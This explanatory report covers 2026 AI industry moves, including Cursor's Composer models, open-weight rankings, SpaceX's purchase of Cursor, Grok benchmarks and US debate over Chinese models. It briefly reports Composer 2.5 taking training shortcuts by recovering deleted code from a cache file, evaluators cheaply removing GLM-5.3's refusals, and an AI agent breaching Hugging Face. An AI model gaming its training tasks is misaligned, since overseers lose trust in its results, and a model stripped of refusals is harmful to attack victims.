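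### Composer 2.5 and what it cost

Composer 2.5 followed in May, again built on K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes to the training. One addresses long tasks, which can take hundreds of steps, so a single score at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of available tools after the model had called one that did not exist. It then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint.

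The other change was to use 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes its tests again. Composer 2.5 sometimes found shortcuts. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Cursor caught such cases with AI monitoring tools. A company that starts from someone else's model still has to do this checking itself.

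On May 20, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) placed the model third on the Coding Agent Index, which averages three programming benchmarks.

| Agent | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5 standard | 62 | $0.07 |

Opus 4.7 cost roughly 60 times as much per task as standard Composer 2.5, and nine times as much as the Fast version, which is the default in Cursor. This comparison somewhat favors Composer because it uses the rivals' most expensive settings. At medium effort, competing agents cost $1.24 to $2.21 a task, still about 18 to 32 times as much as standard Composer 2.5. Cursor also sells the model only inside its own products, so it may set prices partly to attract subscribers, as well as to reflect the cost of running the model.

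Composer 2 had scored 48, and nearly all of the 14-point improvement came from one benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. Scores on the other two benchmarks rose by two and three points. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows that the tests in the index have since changed, so Composer's 62 in May is not directly comparable with the 58 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November.

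Starting from Moonshot's K2.5 saved Cursor a modest share of its training compute. According to Particle.news, a Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute used to train Composer 2. For Composer 2.5 the share was about 15%, with Cursor's own training making up the rest. By those figures, repeating Moonshot's run would have added about a third to Cursor's training compute for Composer 2, and less than a fifth for Composer 2.5. Cursor probably saved more in time, staff and the experiments that precede a final run.

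Further training can also be much cheaper than this. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1. That is about a twentieth of the $5.6 million reported for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on.

### How close open-weight models came in 2026

The models available to build on improved quickly during the year, which gave everyone who built on them a better starting point. The table shows four of the main releases and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

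| Model | Developer | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June | 51 (version 4.1) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | Third overall |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September | Below 31 (version 5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October, weights in November | 55 (version 4.3), 46 (version 5) |

GLM-5.2 became the best open-weight model on June 17, seven points ahead of the next best. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) notes that the model scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 with the same number of parameters, so the improvement did not come from size. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 a task.

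Kimi K3 came a month later. Moonshot charged a third of Claude Fable 5's price for it, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, less than two weeks after it began selling access. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than fits in the memory of 17 Nvidia H100 chips. Few of the people who are free to download such a model can run it on their own equipment.

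Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was near the top only briefly. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it in October (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By November 5, MiMo-V2.6-Pro also trailed Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines that scored 31 (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as Cursor had done with K2.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and wrote that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier. Customers could only rent the model until Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The best open-weight model is now 19 points behind the best closed one on version 5 of the index, where K3.1 Pro scores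 46 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

### Whether the scores carry over to real work

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that results on public coding benchmarks only loosely match how useful a model is in practice. The public tasks are often isolated bug fixes with long, precise instructions. The median task in CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, needs changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and its description is at most a third as long. Public tasks also leak into training data, and their tests mostly check whether code works, while developers also care about readability and speed. CursorBench avoids some of these problems, but Cursor designed it, runs it and trains its models in the same software, which gives Composer an advantage that outsiders cannot measure.

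Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, but it scored 34% on a science benchmark where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which counts an agent's changes only if a project's maintainer would accept them, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, according to Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

Users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them see a smaller difference. On Arena, a site that collects such votes, no Chinese model made the overall top 20 in the week of November 16, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3 was 22nd with a rating of 1,488 and K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1,482, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer to K3's about 56% of the time. But these votes measure taste more than ability, since they rank K3 above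 its stronger successor and Claude Fable 5.2 only seventh.

An open-weight model can also perform differently depending on who runs it. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index in August to measure how much of a model's accuracy each hosting company preserves.

### Why developers give weights away, and why some hold back

Moonshot had a practical reason to release K3's weights. Demand had overwhelmed its servers within days, and published weights let other companies serve the model on their own chips (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Several American hosting companies, including Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten, offered K3 soon after the weights came out (字母榜, *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？*, 2026).

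Open release also brings a young company attention, which helps it find investors and staff. Tech Policy Press adds that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen may become customers of Chinese cloud services. In the United States, Nvidia similarly publishes its Nemotron models in the hope that customizable AI will increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cheap open models also reduce what closed labs can charge, which leaves those labs less money for their next models.

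China's government has its own reasons to encourage this. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argued in March that open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, and that the data these businesses produce can then improve the models.

Developers earn nothing from free downloads, so some release weights late or only for some models. SpaceXAI has published older Grok models and kept new ones closed, and Alibaba did not open a model from its top Max line until August 13, according to 吕 (2026), in *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*. Thinking Machines first sold Inkling 2 Small as a closed model and promised to release the weights later. New licenses for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

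Governments may also limit releases. In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) consider the alarm overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but they note that Beijing could later use the same rules to restrict it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Dean Ball of OpenAI had already written in July that he was surprised China still allowed the release of a model as capable as K3.

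### American companies on Chinese models

In spring 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads, according to 吕. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of people from a single copy. Spending is also a poor measure. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had not paid any Chinese developer for the models they use.

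The investigation by two committees of the House of Representatives produced some of the few concrete figures. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

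The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on November 20. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the argument that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairmen also found that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

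Price alone cannot explain the choice, because Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores nine points higher on the current index. Both charge $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A company that wants a cheap general model can find one in the United States, but it cannot download GPT-6.1 Sol, train it on its own support calls and run it on servers of its choosing.

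### The argument over restrictions

In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI models may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The launch of Composer 2 supports them on this point. DoorDash's experience fits the comparison less well, because although one model inside a larger system would take up to six months to replace, the company could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

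The chairmen's other concern is security. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite an assessment of GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks. Evaluators spent about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in the early autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

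Insecure code is a risk to the companies that use a model, and they can avoid it by choosing a different one. But banning American companies from using GLM-5.3 would do little to prevent attacks like the one in South Korea, because attackers could still download the model.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not a general ban. They also want a standard for recording where models come from and a national effort to build American open-weight models. The Department of Homeland Security had already restricted DeepSeek in civilian federal procurement in October. Brand and Lambert point out that it is unclear how that order applies to DeepSeek models that other companies have trained further, or to models trained on DeepSeek's output.

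Much of the American industry opposed early restrictions when the debate intensified in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should be free to use good Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against premature limits on open weights, and 字母榜 reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed within days. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells chips to companies that run them, while Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from having fewer cheap competitors.

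Anthropic had not signed by July 27. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never sought a general ban and that ordinary open models have public value. But he argued that safeguards are hard to preserve once the strongest models are open, and called for safety tests of all powerful models.

Defenders can use open weights too. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, safety rules kept some closed models from helping with the investigation. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, analyzed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the attack. The committees themselves acknowledge that running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk that customer data reaches China.

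### Limits of the route

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 for software engineering, so its results in that field are little evidence of how well it would draft a contract or plan an experiment. A company that wanted to match Claude or GPT in every field they cover would need training tasks and data for each one, which would eliminate most of the savings.

The base model also becomes outdated. In July, two months after Composer 2.5 came out, Moonshot released K3, which is nearly three times the size of K2.5. Cursor could switch to a newer base, but it would have to repeat its own training, which accounted for 85% of the compute. It also cannot be sure that the next base will be available. Moonshot cannot take back weights that Cursor has already downloaded, but it could keep its next model closed or change the license. The Chinese government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access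 to the most advanced Chinese models.

Cursor has chosen not to depend on this route. When it announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which is now part of the same company. The new model uses ten times as much total compute, in a data center with the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

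## Acquisitions: SpaceX, Cursor and the Grok models

A challenger with enough money can buy a company that has what it lacks. In August 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought Cursor for $60 billion in its own shares. SpaceX had large data centers and its own Grok models, which trailed those of the leading labs. Cursor had a popular code editor and a detailed record of how developers work with AI agents, but not enough compute to build a frontier model by itself. Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came close to some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at a lower price, and the next one briefly tied with OpenAI's best. By November, Musk had conceded that Anthropic was ahead again.

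### From partnership to purchase

SpaceX became an AI developer in February, when it absorbed xAI, the company Musk had founded to build Grok. The unit operated as SpaceXAI when Grok 4.5 came out in July and as SpaceXSI by the end of November. On April 21, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor to build coding models. SpaceX could either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The merger filing dates this option to April 19 and mentions a compute agreement, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*.

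The option gave SpaceX time to see whether the partnership worked. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if Cursor could train a leading coding model on SpaceX's computers. Cursor was reportedly raising money at a $50 billion valuation at the time, so the agreed price was 20% higher.

Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year, according to a Fortune (2026) article on SpaceX's stock-market filing. That would have paid for only about a fifteenth of a computer system like the one at OpenAI's Abilene site.

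SpaceX announced the binding agreement on June 16, days after it first sold shares to the public. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* explains that Cursor's owners would receive SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. SpaceX could therefore keep its cash for data centers, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

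The purchase closed on August 14, according to Cursor (2026). By then the partners had released two models, Grok 4.5 on July 8 and Grok 4.6 on August 12. On November 30, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, the name of its existing terminal-based coding tool. Both products now use Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

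### What each company brought

SpaceX mainly contributed compute from its Colossus data center. Cursor said that limits on training had slowed its growth (Munene, *SpaceX Gains Option to Buy AI Startup Cursor for $60 Billion*). Cursor had built its Composer models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of training its own base model.

Cursor supplied data that is hard to buy elsewhere. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how users work with code and software tools. Public code mostly shows finished programs, while Cursor's data also shows how developers and agents arrived at them, which is closer to what an agent has to learn.

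The two companies describe the role of this data differently. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes "supplemental training" on anonymized data about how people use Cursor. Both descriptions can be true if the data was added after the model had learned from a much larger body of general text. Neither company has published results for a version of the model trained without the Cursor data, so its effect is unknown.

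Cursor also knew how to build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a practice task, the software the model needs to attempt it, and a way to check the result. A model learns little from problems it always solves, so for Grok 4.5 Cursor wanted many problems that even frontier models fail. An engineer specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and improved the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

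The resulting model, Grok 4.5, is broader than Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained specifically for coding. Its training data also included research papers, science and engineering tasks, and office work. Like the Kimi models, it is a mixture-of-experts model. SpaceXAI trained it using tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

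The purchase also brought SpaceX paying customers. Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between August 14 and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), which cites a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At that pace Cursor would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, and SpaceX paid roughly 13 times that amount for it. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that SpaceX earned $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter. Cursor's $608 million was 8% of that total, which also included leases of computing power.

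### How good Grok 4.5 was

SpaceXAI reports results on ten public coding benchmarks. Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on seven of them. It beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger model, on only two of the eight for which the card gives a Fable score. The table shows most of the results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.0 | Fix problems in real projects, using each developer's own harness | 62.0 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
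| DeepSWE v1.1 | Updated version, using one shared harness | 53.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| APEX-SWE | Connect software systems and diagnose failures | 51.2 | 47.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix hard problems that span several files | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Fix problems in several programming languages | 78.0 | 84.4 | 77.8 | – |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete projects that take hours | 29.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
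| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program without seeing its code | 57.2 | 57.1 | 60.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |

Grok 4.5 scored six points higher than Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE version 1.0 and six points lower on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 and used each developer's own harness. Datacurve, which created the benchmark, ran version 1.1 and put every model in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent.

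Grok 4.5 lost nine points between the two versions, while Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each gained three or four, so the new version was not simply harder. Grok 4.5 most likely depended more on its own software than the other models did, but the results cannot prove this because the benchmark and the harness changed together. Developers who use Grok inside SpaceX's coding tools may see something like the first result, while companies that connect the model to their own software will probably see something closer to the second.

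The Terminal-Bench comparison is also uneven, because SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 in its own harness and took the other models' scores from their developers' reports or public rankings. Most of the coding comparisons leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release widely when Grok 4.5 came out.

The card appears to contain at least one mistake. It lists the same two scores, 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Opus 4.8, for both RelBench, which tests predictions from databases, and DeepSearchQA, which tests web research. Someone probably copied one pair of numbers into the wrong place.

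Cursor found a more serious problem with its own benchmark, CursorBench. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor says the size of the effect is unclear. It left CursorBench out of the launch results and has removed the code from the data for future models. A developer that trains on its own users' and engineers' work can easily make this mistake, because the same material is useful for both training and testing.

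Outside coding, the clearest evidence of progress comes from GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis. It scores models by comparing their work in pairs. Grok 4.5 scored 1,535, compared with 1,085 for Grok 4.3. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 93% of the time. Grok 4.5 still trailed Opus 4.8 (1,600) and Fable 5 (1,760), and was only 21 points ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2.

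According to The Information, Musk described Grok 4.5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7, which was already one version old, but much faster.

### Prices

Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at launch. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6, so Grok was not the cheapest model from a large American developer. Cursor also offered a faster version of Grok 4.5 for $4 and $18.

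Grok 4.5's output price is 76% lower than Opus 4.8's, but agents read far more text than they write, so most users would save less. Before any discount for recently processed input, a task with a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $2.06 with Grok 4.5 and $5.25 with Opus 4.8, a saving of 61%. Grok would lose this price advantage only if it used about two and a half times as many tokens as Opus on the same task.

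SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.5 needs half as many steps as other frontier models and uses tokens more efficiently than any model of similar intelligence. If an agent takes half as many steps, its input can shrink by more than half, because it also rereads a shorter record at each step. The bill for a long task could then fall by much more than the difference in list prices.

Selling Grok at a low price also costs SpaceX potential rental income. Axios points out that the company trained Grok 4.5 on the same pool of computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX cannot rent chips to a rival while they are serving Grok customers, so it may eventually have to choose between the two uses.

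### Whether the gain lasted

Grok 4.6 brought SpaceXAI to its highest position, level with OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The model also tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on the separate Agentic Index, which tests how well models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Both scored 59, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

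By early September SpaceXAI had fallen to fourth among the labs, behind Meta as well, and in late October no Grok model was among the top six. Rivals' new models and the October revision of the index may both have contributed to the drop.

In September, Musk said that Grok 4.7 was about as capable as Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and that its handling of images and other media needed work, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). A month earlier, Grok 4.6 had tied with Opus 5 on agent tasks. Musk expected a clear improvement from Grok 4.8, a 2.5-trillion-parameter model due to finish training that week, and thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models.

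Eight weeks later, Grok 4.8 was still unreleased. On November 10, Musk said it was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His admission is more credible than his predictions because he has an obvious interest in praising his own models.

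Even if Musk is right, SpaceX may not lead. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before his remark, and it scores seven points higher than Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. Musk usually compares Grok with Anthropic's Opus models and has repeatedly placed it about one version behind. That gap is much smaller than it was with Grok 4.3, but to close it, SpaceX has to improve faster than Anthropic for several releases in a row, which it has not yet done.

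SpaceX has the resources to make more attempts. It plans to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, about ten times the capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site. If compute is now the main constraint on Grok, the new capacity should help more than buying another software company.

### What the purchase added

Nobody outside the company can tell how much Cursor improved Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI was already training larger models on newer chips, which should have brought some improvement anyway. The largest documented gain over Grok 4.3 was in office work, where data from a code editor should help less than in programming.

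Still, a lack of compute cannot explain why Grok was so far behind before the partnership. At the end of 2025, xAI had more than half of Epoch AI's minimum estimate of Anthropic's compute. Yet Grok 4.3 scored 429 points lower on GDPval-AA v2 than GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, had far less compute. SpaceXAI's methods, data or staff must have been weaker.

Cursor had also shown with Composer 2 that it could make another company's base model much better at coding. Most likely, Cursor's data and training methods account for a substantial part of the improvement in coding, and compute and a better base model account for much of the rest.

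The timing of the Grok releases complicates the case for buying Cursor. SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 while they were still separate companies, so their joint work needed a contract, compute and shared data, but not common ownership. SpaceX could have paid $10 billion for that work without buying Cursor, so owning the company outright cost an additional $50 billion in shares, somewhat more than the price of an Abilene-sized computer system.

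For the extra money, SpaceX got Cursor's revenue and a continuing supply of data from its users, and it kept rivals from buying the company. Fresh data matters because, as Cursor notes, a model stops learning from problems once they become routine. A one-time copy of Cursor's data might have helped with one or two generations of Grok, but ownership gives SpaceX new examples for as long as developers keep using the product.

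### Cursor's neutrality and its suppliers

Developers may have less reason to stay with Cursor now that a model developer owns it. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that many chose the editor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used. A developer could use Claude for one task and GPT for another without changing tools. SpaceX now sells its own model in the same editor and depends on its competitors to keep selling theirs there.

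On August 28, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12. Its contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. That testimony concerned the use of OpenAI's models to train xAI's own. OpenAI also said it would not provide future models to Cursor before November 12, and mentioned its upcoming Astra model.

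The concern about training is understandable because an editor that runs a rival's model handles both the developer's requests and the model's answers, which is the material a company needs for distillation. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 partly on interactions between developers and agents, but its launch post does not specify which companies' models those agents used. OpenAI competes with Grok and may also have wanted to weaken a rival's product, whatever the merits of its complaint.

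OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. OpenAI credited the agreement to technical progress by the two companies' teams. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

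Constantin notes that even after a cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. This option would have been less convenient, but it limits how much damage any one supplier can do. A cutoff would also have hurt OpenAI, since Cursor's customers are a market for its models and could easily have switched to Claude.

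Anthropic and Google also still supply models for the product, and the terminal version supports several open-weight models. Both companies rent compute from SpaceX, so they have reasons to avoid a dispute. But Grok Build competes directly with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started in either tool. This makes it easier to take customers from the companies that supply its models.

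The revenue figures so far are little help in judging whether customers are leaving, because they end on September 30, a month after OpenAI's notice and two months before Cursor lost its name. SpaceX's results for the last quarter of 2026 will be a better test.

In an earlier case of a supplier cutting access, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a code editor that competed with Cursor. The purchase later fell through. A code editor that relies on outside models can therefore lose some of its value as soon as one model developer tries to buy it, because the others may restrict its access to their models.

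### Meta and deals that hire a team

After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in spring 2025, Meta spent most of its money on people instead of a product. In June it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its new AI lab. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple, and offered some of them pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

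Meta's 2026 models are much more competitive. In early September, about 15 months after the Scale deal, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among the labs, one place ahead of SpaceXAI. By late October, neither lab had a model in the top six. Meta therefore reached about the same position as SpaceX without buying a company like Cursor, although it took longer. Meta also spent heavily on data centers during that time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

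Scale had the same neutrality problem as Cursor. It prepared data for several competing labs, and its work could reveal what each lab was trying to teach its models. OpenAI and Google reduced or ended their work with Scale after Meta bought its stake. Meta could accept losing customers more easily than SpaceX could, because Meta mainly wanted Wang and his colleagues, while SpaceX also paid for Cursor's customers.

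In some earlier deals, the larger company didn't buy the startup, but hired its founders and many of its researchers and paid it for a license to its technology. The payment compensated the startup's investors, who would otherwise have lost much of the value of their shares. A deal like this brings in the new staff sooner than a full purchase would and is less likely to face a long competition review.

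In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, the developer of a chatbot called Pi, and reportedly paid about $650 million. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024 for a reported $2.7 billion. Its hires included Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who had left Google three years earlier. He became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models.

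These hires have had different results. Google is a leading lab today, but it was already one of the strongest AI developers before Shazeer came back. Microsoft was not among the seven labs in Artificial Analysis' September ranking, two and a half years after it hired the Inflection team. A small group of experienced researchers can improve a lab that already has good models and enough compute, but hiring them does not guarantee that the lab will reach the frontier.

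Google's deal with Windsurf in July 2025 is the closest comparison to the purchase of Cursor. Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and to license its technology. Another startup, Cognition, bought what remained, including the editor and its customers. SpaceX paid 25 times as much for Cursor, but it got the whole company, including the users whose work can help train the next Grok models.

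## Renting computing power from a rival

SpaceX has more computing power than its Grok models need, and since May 2026 it has rented much of it to companies whose models compete with Grok. Anthropic is the largest customer, and Google is another. A lab that rents can skip the year or so it takes to build and equip a large data center, but the rent is high and its rival may be able to take the machines back.

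### Why a company would supply a competitor

SpaceX built Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, to train and run Grok. It holds about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of the world's AI computing. By spring 2026, SpaceX was moving its training to the newer Colossus 2. The company's stock-market prospectus presents the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity," as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

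SpaceX had already paid for the building and machines, so most of the rent is profit after electricity and a small staff. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a famous customer helped it present itself to investors as a cloud company.

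Anthropic, by contrast, had too little computing power. Demand for Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, its agent for office work, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Labs usually order computing capacity years ahead, and nobody had ordered enough for twelvefold growth. Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX machines mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

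If SpaceX had refused to rent to Anthropic, it would have slowed a competitor for some months, until Anthropic found chips elsewhere, and lost more than $1 billion a month in rent.

### The Anthropic lease in both companies' filings

Anthropic announced the deal on May 6 without giving a price. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that the rent was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months (quoted in Willison, 2026). By then the lease also covered part of Colossus 2, and by June it included about 325,000 GPUs in total.

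The lease had grown by the time Anthropic filed its own prospectus on October 26. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter about company filings, compares the two sets of terms.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December |
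| Total over the full term | $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Earliest notice | After three months, about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days, either side | 90 days, either side |

Anthropic repeated the October terms in an amended filing on November 10, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

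The notice terms matter more than the total. Under the June terms, either company could have left the deal by early November. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that under the October terms, one agreement can end in early April 2027 at the soonest and the other in late May. Even at the full combined rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $18.6 billion for the six months from December through May. Its firm obligation from December on is therefore at most about 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum.

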